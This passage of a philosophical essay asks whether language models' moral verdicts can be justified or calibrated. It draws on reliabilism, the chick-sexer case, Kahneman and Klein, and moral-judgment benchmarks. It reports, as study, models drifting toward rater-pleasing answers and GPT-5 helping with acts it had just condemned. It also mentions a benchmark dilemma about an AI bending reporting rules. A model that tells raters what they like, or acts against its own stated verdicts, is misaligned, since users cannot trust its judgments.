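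Lyons, a reliabilist, answers that a non-inferential belief needs more than a reliable source. It must come from what he calls a primal system, which develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. The person also can't observe the system's workings by introspection. Truetemp's implant doesn't qualify because it is neither learned nor innate. Lyons contrasts Norman with an alien whose whole species has evolved clairvoyance, and whose belief does seem justified. Beddor doubts that origins matter this much. He imagines the alien's cousin, who was born without the power and acquired it an hour later from radioactive waste, and he thinks her beliefs are just as justified.

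Goldman's own answer is that Norman does have evidence against his belief. If he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept turning out true, and he hasn't. Beddor tests this answer with Baby Norman, who lies in his crib and knows by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby hasn't lived long enough to expect a track record, and Beddor thinks his belief is justified. Goldman's answer looks like the best of the replies, because it explains why the adult's belief seems so much worse than the baby's. But it concedes to BonJour that a judge's other information can take away the justification that a reliable process gave her. Beddor admits that reliabilists still have trouble explaining how this happens in terms of reliability alone.

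Phenomenal conservatives can treat both men much the same way. If it strongly seems to Norman that the president is in New York, he has some justification, which his background knowledge about clairvoyants then defeats. If he has the belief without its seeming true to him, he has no justification to begin with.

### The chick sexer

Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, when the two look almost identical. In the story philosophers tell, an experienced sorter puts nearly every chick in the right box but can't say how she does it. Robert Brandom gives a similar example of an archaeologist who can tell that a pottery fragment is Toltec before she uses her microscope and reagents. He thinks we can credit such people with knowledge because they are reliable, even if they can't offer reasons.

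Most people find it much easier to accept that the chick sexer has knowledge than that Norman does. This may not favour reliabilism, because she also has evidence of her accuracy, which Norman lacks. When the chicks grow up, the hatchery learns which were hens, and she hears how well she did. Although she can't say what marks this chick as female, she can say that she is right 98 times out of 100, which satisfies the milder access view.

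To see where the theories differ, we have to take her record away. A trainee in her first week might already sort chicks accurately, though nobody has told her so. A reliabilist would say her beliefs are already justified, but BonJour would say they aren't until she has heard her results. A second trainee might find that the chicks seem male or female just as vividly, but be right only half the time. Anyone deciding whose boxes to ship would care only about this difference in accuracy. Huemer would still give both trainees the same initial justification, whereas a reliabilist would give it only to the first.

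### A model in the same positions

Suppose a model reads that an employer has withheld a farm worker's wages and answers "wrong". Suppose also that its way of reaching such verdicts is reliable, but nobody has tested it. If the model has beliefs, this one is justified on the simple reliabilist theory. It isn't justified on the access view, because nothing available to the model supports trusting the verdict.

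It is less clear whether the model is more like Norman or Baby Norman. A model trained on recent text has learned from many descriptions of what models get wrong, including some about moral judgment. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models show some human biases more strongly than people do. If a person had read as much about her own unreliability, she would have an undercutting defeater. To say the same of a model, we would need to decide whether information it could repeat on request counts as evidence it has when it answers in one word.

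Training is closer to Lyons's combination of learning and innate constraints than to Truetemp's implant, because it adjusts the weights gradually in response to examples, within limits set by the model's design. The model does resemble Truetemp in that others set up the process and it had no say. Some reliabilists would ask instead whether the process is reliable in conditions where it can fulfil its function. Truetemp's device easily meets this condition, because his doctor built it to track temperature. A model's developers may have built it to predict labels or to please raters, and it could fulfil that function perfectly while its moral verdicts were false.

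Of the three, the chick sexer is the most useful comparison. A model with a good record on checked cases would satisfy reliabilists, and its developers would have a reason to trust it. To satisfy the access view, the model itself would also need that reason. A record stored only on the developers' server wouldn't provide it, but they could include the record in the text the model reads before it answers. Getting a record is hard because moral verdicts aren't confirmed later, as a chick's sex is when it matures. It depends on whether anyone can calibrate moral judgments.

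Even with a record, we would have to decide which process it describes. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. In Beddor's example, a woman sees a maple tree through her window one Tuesday afternoon. Her belief comes from perception, vision, vision in good light and vision on a Tuesday, and each of these may have a different error rate. The earlier model that had copied its labellers' prejudice was right in 95% of cases but wrong in every case that concerned farm workers. Its verdict that withholding a farm worker's wages was fine came from a reliable process if that process was "judging described acts", but from an unreliable one if it was "judging acts done to farm workers". Reliabilists haven't agreed on a rule for choosing between such descriptions. It seems wise to distrust any claim that a model is reliable unless the claim comes with a description of the cases it covers.

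### Whether anything seems wrong to a model

Huemer's principle applies only to judges to whom things seem true. Most of its defenders think a seeming is a kind of experience. On that view, if models have no experiences, nothing seems wrong to them, and the principle gives their verdicts no justification. Lyons allows for unconscious appearances, which a model might have, but he thinks they justify a belief only if a reliable process produces them.

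Huemer's account gives good reason to think that a high output probability couldn't stand in for a seeming. He distinguishes a seeming even from an inclination to believe. A man may be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven because he wants to go there, though it doesn't seem true to him. An output probability is at most an inclination to produce a word, and we can change it without changing anything that resembles a seeming. For example, if we tell a model to answer "fine" whatever it reads, the probability of "fine" may rise to 0.99 even for the burning cat.

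The probability of a single word can also understate a model's inclination to condemn. A model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.45, "unacceptable" 0.30 and "immoral" 0.20. No single word is very likely, but adding up the synonyms gives condemnation a probability of 0.95, though this total still measures an inclination.

Seemings tend to persist when beliefs change. It still seems true to many people that every description picks out a set, although mathematicians have shown that this leads to contradictions. So a better candidate for a seeming in a model would be an internal state that stayed the same when instructions changed the model's answer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) hints at what researchers might find. The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, on six kinds of moral concern,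 such as harm and cheating. When two concerns conflicted in a dilemma, the model's internal pattern was partly made up of the patterns for each concern, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The study concludes that the model represents the tension itself and hasn't already resolved it. If that pattern is anything like a seeming, it is a seeming that the case is difficult, which would not support the verdict "wrong".

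### When expert intuition is reliable

The chick sexer shows that a person can be reliable without citing grounds, but many people with strong intuitions are unreliable. Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of confident professionals and Klein on the successes of experts such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the judge must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

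Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, opponents usually punish a bad move within the hour, and strong players need about ten years to learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Firefighting is messier, but fires spread in fairly regular ways. Klein's commanders usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads, and carried it out if they found no flaw, without comparing options. Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a real counterpart to the chick sexer. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. So a judge may have grounds she can't state, and other people can sometimes discover them.

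Long-range political forecasting fails, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure more to the environment than to the experts. In their example, if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify.

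Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and became more confident each time a hunch was confirmed.

### Whether moral judgment meets the conditions

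Someone could use these findings to attack moral intuition:

1. An intuition deserves trust only if valid cues exist and the judge has learned them from feedback.
2. Moral cases offer no valid cues.
3. Even if they do, nobody gets feedback on whether a moral verdict was correct.
4. So moral intuitions don't deserve trust.

Since the first premise requires both cues and feedback, either of the next two would be enough for the conclusion.

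Kahneman and Klein don't quite support the first premise. They were writing mostly about predictions and decisions, where a cue is valid if it has a stable connection with what happens next, and an act's wrongness isn't a later event. Ross and Audi would add that we can know that promises count for something just by understanding the claim, without feedback. They may be right about such simple principles. But Ross didn't think a verdict on a whole act was self-evident, and a model has learned whatever it can do from examples, so the premise is reasonable both for verdicts on whole acts and for models.

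The second premise is too strong. Supervenience guarantees that exactly similar cases have the same moral status, and many wrongs recur in similar forms. Lying to old people to get their money, for example, looks much the same from year to year. McDowell might object that the cues have no common shape in non-moral terms, whereas Kahneman and Klein want cues that someone could specify, at least in principle. But "he deceived her" is specific enough to learn from. The premise is more plausible where the rightness of an act depends on its distant results, as Moore thought it often does. Someone who judges that a war is justified because of what it will do for the region over thirty years is making the kind of forecast Tetlock studied, and her moral sensitivity won't help her make it.

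The third premise is the strongest. A commander who misjudges a building sees it collapse, but an employer who wrongly keeps a worker's wages sees his bank balance go up, and the worker may be too frightened to complain. Most of the feedback people get on their moral verdicts is other people's approval. *The independence of medical ethics* quotes Peter Singer's point that parents and teachers who were religious believers, or had learned from believers, shaped many of our moral intuitions. In a village that shuns anyone who speaks up for farm workers, nearly everyone will report that the workers are treated fairly. A villager could take this agreement as confirmation, much as the doctor did with his typhoid cases.

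People do get feedback on some of the grounds. Someone who was humiliated by a joke, or who felt deceived, may tell you so. Some learning may not need correction at all. *The neural circuitry of expertise* argues that experts can learn the categories of their field from exposure to its regularities, without reward. Someone might learn to tell a lie from an honest mistake this way. Kahneman and Klein say that people who are skilled at one part of their job but not another have "fractionated expertise", which they think is the usual situation. Moral judges probably have it too. A person can be very good at noticing that someone has been humiliated without having had useful feedback on how much it matters.

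Models trained on human approval get more feedback than any fire commander, and they get it fast, but it shows what raters approve of, not whether the verdict is correct. Suppose raters like the answer "wrong" in 8 out of 10 cases of wage theft and the answer "it depends" in 9 out of 10. Training will push the model towards "it depends", even if every case is plainly wrong. The model can satisfy both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions and acquire a real skill at predicting what raters will like.

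That skill may still be worth having. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality tests. He then built a simple statistical model of how heavily each clinician weighed each of 11 test scales. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people give different answers to the same case on different days, whereas each model applied its clinician's policy every time. A model of moral raters could similarly be better than any one of them. But consistency removes only the errors that vary, so a prejudice that a rater applies every day would remain. Goldberg could tell that his models were better only because the patients already had independent diagnoses.

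### When the reasons run out

People sometimes keep a moral verdict after every reason they give for it has been rebutted. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and they study it with stories about acts that break a taboo without hurting anybody. In a well-known story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats the dog. A typical participant says this is wrong because the family might get ill, and the interviewer points out that they cooked the meat thoroughly. She then says it would upset the neighbours, and the interviewer replies that nobody saw. In the end she may say that she can't explain why, but it is still wrong.

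The participant kept her verdict when her reasons failed, which suggests that those reasons didn't produce it. The verdict could still be more than prejudice. The nurses couldn't explain their judgments either, and they were right about the infants. Prichard would expect reasons to run out at some point, because he thought that people grasp an obligation directly. There may also be grounds that the interviewer never addressed, such as what the family owed to an animal that had trusted them. If he replies that only harm can make an act wrong, he is relying on a moral premise of his own, which the participant may find less obvious than her verdict.

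Huemer argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* that our intuitions about a bizarre scenario may really come from a more familiar one that resembles it. In ordinary life, people who eat their pets are likely to be callous or desperate. The participant may be responding to that, even though the story rules it out. Her intuition could then be reliable in general but mistaken about this family. To find out, we would have to know what her verdict depends on, and we can learn very little about that from her failure to give reasons in the interview.

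*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave stories of this kind to three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. Their judgments resembled people's but were slightly more lenient, and the models were less likely to say that someone should stop the act. As in people, the models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it would bother someone, not on how harmful they rated it. The study concludes that the structure of human moral intuition can emerge from language alone. That is a fair conclusion about the pattern of answers, but the result doesn't show that anything bothered the models. A model could learn to rate both wrongness and bother from what people write about eating pets, so we would expect the same result from opinion-tracking.

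Models may also be harder to dumbfound than people. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that all 13 of its models justified their choices mainly in terms of the two highest stages on a standard scale of moral development, and did so very consistently across dilemmas. People's justifications are spread much more widely across the stages. A model that can always cite a principle will never have to say "I can't explain it", even when the principle had no effect on its verdict.

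The dog study's second experiment is more troubling. The researchers let GPT-5 carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped users who asked directly for help with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly intended harm. One explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't believe its verdicts in any sense that guides what it does, in which case it can't know that the acts are wrong, however reliable the verdicts are. Another is that it believes them but treats harmless taboos as the user's own business, as many people do.

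## Whether moral judgments can be calibrated

Calibrating a source of judgments means checking it against answers we know independently, as the hatchery does with its chick sexer once the chicks grow up. We get no such confirmation of moral verdicts, so some philosophers conclude that nobody can calibrate moral intuitions. If they are right, it is hard to see how anyone could establish a track record for a model's verdicts either.

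### Galileo's telescope

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. According to the philosopher Robert Cummins, the proper reply was to point the telescope at things of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what it distorted. He thinks philosophers can't check intuitions this way.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, starts from the usual method of moral philosophy, which is to adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. He says this is ordinary scientific method under a new name. But a scientific theory is only as convincing as the observations behind it, and scientists trust their observations partly because they can calibrate their sources. If intuitions about cases are to serve as observations, they need to be calibrated too.

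That requires a test key, meaning a set of cases with the right answers. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists four conditions that Cummins puts on it:

1. The key gives access to whatever the intuitions are about, such as wrongness.
2. Its answers don't come from the intuitions under test.
3. Its answers don't come from another source that itself needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
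4. It doesn't rely on cases that everyone already agrees on.

Cummins thinks only a finished theory of right and wrong could meet all four. We could accept such a theory for its simplicity and fertility, without relying on intuition. But we could also use the finished theory to judge whether the student in the exam hall did wrong, so we would no longer need the onlooker's intuition. Since intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed", Cummins concludes that it is useless as evidence.

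He also suspects that intuitions come from theories people hold without realising it, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. Anyone who dislikes an opponent's intuition can then blame it on a bad hidden theory, and the opponent can't prove otherwise. A model's verdict is even easier to dismiss this way, because critics can blame the training data.

### Calibrating eyesight

Irikefe replies that the conditions are too strict, and that even Galileo's telescope fails them. People knew the size and colour of the test objects by looking and measuring, and those methods need calibrating as well. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that Galileo could check the telescope only against things on earth, such as towers. The moon might have been different in kind, and opponents such as Martin Horky used that possibility against Galileo.

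By Cummins's third condition, no one has ever calibrated anyone's eyesight either. An ophthalmologist tests your vision with a chart, but she relies on her own eyes to do it. If someone has tested hers, that person relied on eyes as well, so the chain must end with eyes that nobody has tested. Irikefe thinks the condition is wrong, since eye tests plainly work.

Brian Weatherson contrasts perception, which comes in several kinds, so that we can check sight against touch, with intuition, which doesn't seem to divide in this way. Irikefe answers that touch needs calibrating as much as sight does, so this would be like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one. That is less convincing than his point about the eye test. The two thermometers work in different ways and are unlikely to go wrong by the same amount at the same moment, so if they agree over a wide range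 of temperatures, we have some reason to trust both. Moral judgment seems to lack a second method, working in a different way, that it could be checked against.

Avner Baz argues that if you misperceive something in everyday life, you may bump into it, whereas the worst that can happen if you misjudge a philosopher's invented case is that other philosophers disagree with you. Irikefe replies that having something at stake can make people worse judges. In one survey, nearly 700 American adults saw photographs of two presidential inaugurations and said which crowd was larger. Among Trump voters, 15% picked the photograph of his inauguration, which showed a half-empty space, compared with 3% of non-voters.

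Irikefe also cites evidence that answers to invented cases are connected to everyday morality. Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who were more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000, also saw less wrong in sacrificing one person to save several. The correlation was modest, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is a fair reply to Baz, who had claimed there was no connection. But the study measured people's judgments in both cases, so it doesn't show whether either set of judgments was correct.

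### From easy cases to harder ones

Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues proposed a weaker method in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). Suppose you check a kitchen scale with certified weights of one and two kilograms, and you know that its spring stretches in proportion to the load. You can then trust the scale at one and a half kilograms, and probably at three, though you have no certified weights for those loads. You shouldn't trust it at fifty, where the spring would no longer stretch proportionally.

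Weinberg's group calls this extrapolative calibration. The known weights are the partial certified basis, and the facts about the spring are the theory of the instrument. The group thought philosophers did not yet have a good way to apply the method but might find one. Everyday intuitions offered a certified basis, but nobody had a theory that would extend their reliability to philosophers' cases. A theory could extend the reliability of expert intuitions, but nobody had certified those intuitions.

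Irikefe thinks the method can already work, in four steps:

1. Start with easy everyday judgments, such as that someone knows something or that an act is cruel.
2. Add a theory of the instrument. Irikefe's is that people judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities they use every day. Jennifer Nagel, who holds a similar view, compares judging whether someone in a story has knowledge to recognising a friend's face. For moral cases, Irikefe appeals to a socially learned skill at telling what the facts of a situation give us reason to do.
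3. Extend the trust only to mundane cases, whose events could easily happen in the world as it is. Winning the lottery counts as mundane, however unlikely it is, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. A person splitting in two doesn't count, because the laws of biology would have to change.
4. Test the cases in experiments, and drop any on which people's answers depend on irrelevant things such as wording.

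The third step makes the second more plausible. Ordinary chess players can cope with a position they have never seen because the board and pieces are the same. The fourth step can overrule the third, since the verdict on a mundane case may still change with its wording.

Irikefe's best evidence comes from a story about knowledge. A man rings a hospital and hears that a patient with his wife's name is there. He concludes that his wife is in hospital, and he is right, but she is in a different one. Researchers put this story to people in 23 countries, and between about 70% and 90% gave the answer most philosophers give, that he doesn't know. An early experiment suggested that judgments about Truetemp, the man with the implanted thermometer, depended on which case people had read just before, but later experiments didn't consistently reproduce the effect.

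These results show that the judgments are stable, but stable judgments can be mistaken. Stability may be good evidence of correctness for judgments about knowledge, since "know" presumably means something close to what competent speakers use it for. It is much weaker evidence for judgments about wrongness, since whole societies have used the word "wrong" competently while approving of slavery.

The restriction to mundane cases doesn't help with errors of that kind. It excludes stories about people who split in two, but slavery was an ordinary part of life wherever people practised it, and so is an employer withholding a farm worker's wages. Prejudice mostly affects judgments about familiar situations. The labellers who thought it was fine to withhold the wages would have called that an easy case and included it in the certified basis.

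Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, raises a difficulty about hard cases. Physicists can disagree about theory and still agree about what they observed, but people consult a moral expert when they disagree about the verdict itself or can't reach one, and those cases are the least like the easy ones. Cholbi thinks that a moral expert therefore needs to know the correct moral theory, both to be an expert and to give others reason to trust her. A particularist of Dancy's kind might judge every case correctly and still be unable to tell anyone how much to trust her next verdict. Particularism also makes extrapolation harder, because if a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a good record on simple cases is weaker evidence of reliability on complicated ones.

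Calibration therefore works best when the new cases closely resemble the ones used to test the judge. Someone who judges cheating well in written exams can probably judge it well in oral ones. We would need a much better theory of how that person reaches verdicts before we could use the same record to support their verdicts on euthanasia.

### Weather forecasters and moral experts

Sarah McGrath thinks the lack of a check also makes it hard to know whose moral judgment to trust. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, she compares moral experts with weather forecasters. If an app forecasts rain within half an hour, you can check by going outside, without knowing any meteorology. You can judge a cobbler by whether his shoes last. But Peter Singer is a utilitarian and Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, so their theories sometimes imply different verdicts, and we would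 have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable.

Pierson and Gibert put an awkward consequence of this to her. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still recognise a good guide by whether they reach their destination, but someone with terrible moral judgment has no comparable check and will choose advisers who share it.

McGrath thinks this problem is serious but only a difference of degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust, though the absence of unrest is only weak evidence that it is just, since people who are frightened enough stay quiet. She also suggests that if I have usually come to agree with you after thinking further about our past disagreements, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree.

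In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) argues that we can sometimes tell who is more likely to be mistaken without being able to identify an expert. McGrath came to accept, in reply to Nathan King, that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgment. As Sherman points out, no independent check shows that financial interests distort moral judgment, but we know that they distort judgment about other things. Defenders of slavery also relied on false beliefs about race, which we can refute without first settling any moral question.

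This seems the most promising of these suggestions, because we can examine what went into a judgment without already knowing the right answer. We can check a model's judgments the same way. If its answers imply that farm workers usually get free housing and meals, when they don't, we have a reason to distrust its verdicts about their pay.

### Whether training makes philosophers reliable

Someone might hope to use moral philosophers' judgments as an answer key. Experiments have cast doubt on ordinary people's moral intuitions, but some philosophers reply that their training makes their own intuitions better, an argument called the expertise defence. Its supporters point out that nobody distrusts mathematicians' intuitions about infinite series just because untrained people have bad ones.

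Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* responds to an objection Jesper Ryberg makes to this comparison. Ryberg observes that a beginner shown a difficult proof or chess position usually has no intuition about it, which suggests that experts got theirs from experience. He contrasts this with difficult moral cases, about which people with no philosophical training have immediate and strong intuitions. Rini replies that laypeople also have confident opinions about how objects move, what disease they have and whether a defendant is guilty, but we still believe there are expert physicists, doctors and judges.

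Ryberg also objects that we can check a moral intuition only against other intuitions, whereas we can check a mathematician's intuition against a proof and a chess player's against the result of the game. Rini answers that the same is true of perception, since we can assess one perception only by how well it fits with others. She says this of physics, medicine and law too, where experts justify a claim by how well it fits with other observations, principles or precedents.

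This works better for law than for medicine. If a doctor says that a patient will recover and the patient dies the next day, the doctor was wrong. Rini anticipates this point and suggests that even such checks may depend partly on medical theory, which may be true of some diagnoses but is hardly true of a death. Law is closer to morality because judges check a decision mostly against other decisions. But courts' decisions also help to make the law, whereas few people think that philosophers' verdicts make acts wrong.

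Rini argues that critics can't dismiss philosophers' intuitions merely because moral philosophy differs from mathematics. She leaves it to experiments to show whether philosophers are less prone to bias, and notes that the experiments so far make this advantage look doubtful. Her argument also relies on the idea that critics of a long-established practice bear the burden of proof. There is no established practice of trusting models' moral verdicts, so a developer who wanted to use the expertise defence for a model would have to supply the evidence.

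### Trying these checks on a model

Easy cases that people agree on are more useful for testing a model than Cummins's fourth condition suggests. He thought a test was pointless if we already know that everyone, including the person we are testing, agrees on the answers, but we don't know this about a new model. Suppose it gets all of 300 varied easy cases right. A model with a 1% error rate on such cases would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so we can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%.

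That conclusion covers only cases of the same kind. Extending it to other kinds requires a theory of the instrument, which here is the model, and Irikefe's theory is about people. Training text probably discusses easy cases the most, so it may include close copies of all 300, and the model may handle an unfamiliar case differently. Even an everyday case can be rare in text. Neighbours often quarrel about whose turn it is to clear a shared drain, for example, but few of them write about it.

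McGrath's idea about coming round to someone's view suggests testing a model on questions where opinion later changed. Today's models have been trained on the later opinion, so we learn very little from their condemnation of slavery. We would have to train a model only on text from before the change. Even then, that text might include abolitionists' writings, and the model might simply repeat a minority view.

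We would also have to count the model's misses. Suppose it disagreed with the majority of its time on 50 questions, and opinion later moved its way on 20 of them. Those 20 may not show good judgment, because a model that condemned almost everything, including lending at interest and women riding bicycles, would also get some questions right. McGrath makes a similar point about utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women, and she thinks this counts in favour of their view, but we would need to compare it with the record of rival schools. The test also assumes that later opinion is better. In the case of slavery, we have some independent reason to think so, because financial interest and false beliefs about race influenced earlier opinion.

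A user could run a smaller version by recording every disagreement with a model and counting how often she later comes to agree with it. But if the model is persuasive, she may change her mind whether or not it is right, so she would do better to think the questions over without it.

Coherence is easier to measure, and it can reveal mistakes without an answer key. Suppose we write 100 pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the employer's name, and the model gives opposite verdicts on 12 pairs. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the model's error rate is at least 6% (12 of 200 verdicts). This test puts no upper limit on the error rate, because a model that approved of withholding every farm worker's wages would be perfectly coherent if it also held that farm workers don't matter. Sherman accepts that most defences of slavery could probably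 be made logically consistent, though he thinks a more demanding standard of coherence might still favour the abolitionists.

### Ten judges with the same training data

The remaining possibility is to check a model's moral verdicts against those of other models. But if models from ten companies all classify an act as wrong, their agreement may not amount to ten independent confirmations.

Suppose each of ten models answers "wrong" or "fine" and is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be right in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰) and all ten would be wrong in one case in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so a unanimous verdict would be practically certain to be correct.

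Now suppose that all ten models learned from text with the same prejudice, which makes them wrong together in 5% of cases, the share of farm-worker cases among the 10,000 labelled acts. In the other 95%, each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, so each is still right 90% of the time overall. All ten are right in about 55% of cases (0.95 × 0.947¹⁰) and all wrong in about 5%. A unanimous verdict is therefore correct about 55 times in 60, or 92% of the time.

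One model alone was right 90% of the time, so the other nine added about two percentage points. Two equally accurate models would do far better if their errors were independent. Both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so a verdict they agreed on would be right about 99% of the time.

A standard formula covers the more general case in which we average the judges' verdicts. If the errors of *n* equally good judges have a correlation of *r*, their average is as steady as that of this many independent judges:

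*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In this example *r* is about 0.47, so the ten models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The figure is higher than the unanimous cases suggest because averaging helps where the models split. As *n* grows, the figure approaches 1/*r*, which here is about 2.1, so even a thousand such models would be equivalent to little more than two independent ones.

The 5% is invented, and the real figure would be hard to find. We can easily measure how often models agree, but they will agree often whether they share a prejudice or are all good judges. To tell these apart, we need to know the right answers. We could measure how often models make the same mistakes in arithmetic or medicine, where there are answers to check against, but their moral errors may not overlap to the same degree.

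### What convergence could show

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, has asked whether convergence between models is evidence about morality itself. It could be evidence only if the models would have been less likely to converge on a verdict that was false. Suppose they would agree on a verdict 95% of the time if it were true, and 90% of the time if it were merely what most of their training text implied. Their agreement would then favour the first explanation over the second by a ratio of only 95 to 90.

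McGrath says that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Their agreement would be some evidence of expertise because Kantians and utilitarians start with very different views and are keen to find fault with one another. By contrast, models from different companies mostly start from similar text, and developers tune many of them towards answers that similar people like.

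Better evidence would come from models trained on very different texts. If one model were trained only on classical Chinese texts and another only on modern European ones, and both condemned a practice that most of the writers in each collection accepted, shared text couldn't easily explain the agreement. Shared human nature still might, since most people dislike pain and care for their children. A defender of Enoch's third-factor explanation could welcome this and say that those common attitudes are roughly correct. A sceptic could say that we had learned something about human beings but nothing yet about right and wrong. If wrongness depends on the responses of well-informed, impartial people, then facts about human beings are more closely tied to right and wrong, and the models might be useful evidence of what those responses would be.

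Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. Ten models with similar training might split six to four over whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. If the question has a single right answer, at least four of the verdicts are wrong. The split also shows that the shared data didn't settle the question for all ten, so someone who consulted only one model wouldn't know how easily the answer could have gone the other way.

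## How well models judge moral cases, and what agreement with people shows

Most of the evidence about models' moral judgment comes from comparing them with people. Early studies mainly compared verdicts. Some later ones tested whether a model picks out the considerations that people think relevant, or looked at what it would do next in a filmed scene. The results range from poor to better than human, and much of the debate is about what the scores measure.

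### Delphi

Delphi, a 2021 system, is the clearest example because all it did was judge cases. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in a phrase and got a few words back. For example, Delphi answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. On examples it hadn't seen in training, it matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general language model at the time.

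*A Word on Machine Ethics*, by Zeerak Talat and colleagues, argues that Delphi turns a description of opinion into a prescription. The training data record what certain people think about killing bears, but Delphi outputs "It's wrong", and someone who asks before acting will read that as advice.

Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi is descriptive, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethical theory should sometimes give way to common sense and that widely held beliefs should sometimes give way to the requirements of justice. They meant Delphi to supply only the common sense. This is a fair account of the project, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because the public sent Delphi more than four million queries and used it without constraints from theory. The group also called its training data a "moral textbook", although the data record people's opinions.

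In 2021, the Delphi group took GPT-3's poor score as confirmation that machines need explicit moral teaching. General models have since learned to discuss moral cases well without a special collection of verdicts like Delphi's, so Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. The group published a journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, under the more cautious title *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

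Researchers have continued to score models the way they scored Delphi, by comparing verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 used this method. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched.

### Twelve stories, then twelve more

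Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, studied the analysis behind moral verdicts. They gave 12 short moral stories from earlier research to six models and to members of the public. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, say how much each one mattered and why, reach an overall judgment, and note any missing information. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, without knowing which came from models, and chose the better one for each task.

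The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. If one system's score is higher than another's by *b*, the method predicts that it will win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human answers at picking out relevant features, so we would expect judges to prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people at this, and no model did significantly worse than people on any measure. The human answers were fairly strong, because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six for each story.

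A second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details added. It also included answers from professional philosophers and 586 new judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below the public at picking out relevant features, which corresponds to winning about 41% of contests. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were also significantly worse than people at this, and the other three models did about as well as people. The models had no significant disadvantage in giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

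Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual test stories make it easy for a model to spot what matters morally. If a story says that someone "steals", its author has already marked what matters. This explanation is plausible, but the second set of stories differed from the first in several ways. It was noisier, but it was also new to the models, and most of its judges came from Britain instead of North America. With only 12 stories in each set, it is hard to say which change produced the reversal.

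The philosophers did no better than the public on any measure. Their training may not help with such stories, a possibility that Rini left for experiments to test. Or it may help in ways that untrained judges can't recognize, in which case those judges' preferences are also weak evidence about the models.

The reversal may also be out of date. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases and found that they listed much the same morally relevant features with and without distracting material. This shows that the lists were stable but doesn't show that they were correct.

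### A thousand dilemmas with experts' criteria

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, replaced the judges' preferences with marking criteria. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system has to decide for itself what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules so that scarce medicine reaches sick children.

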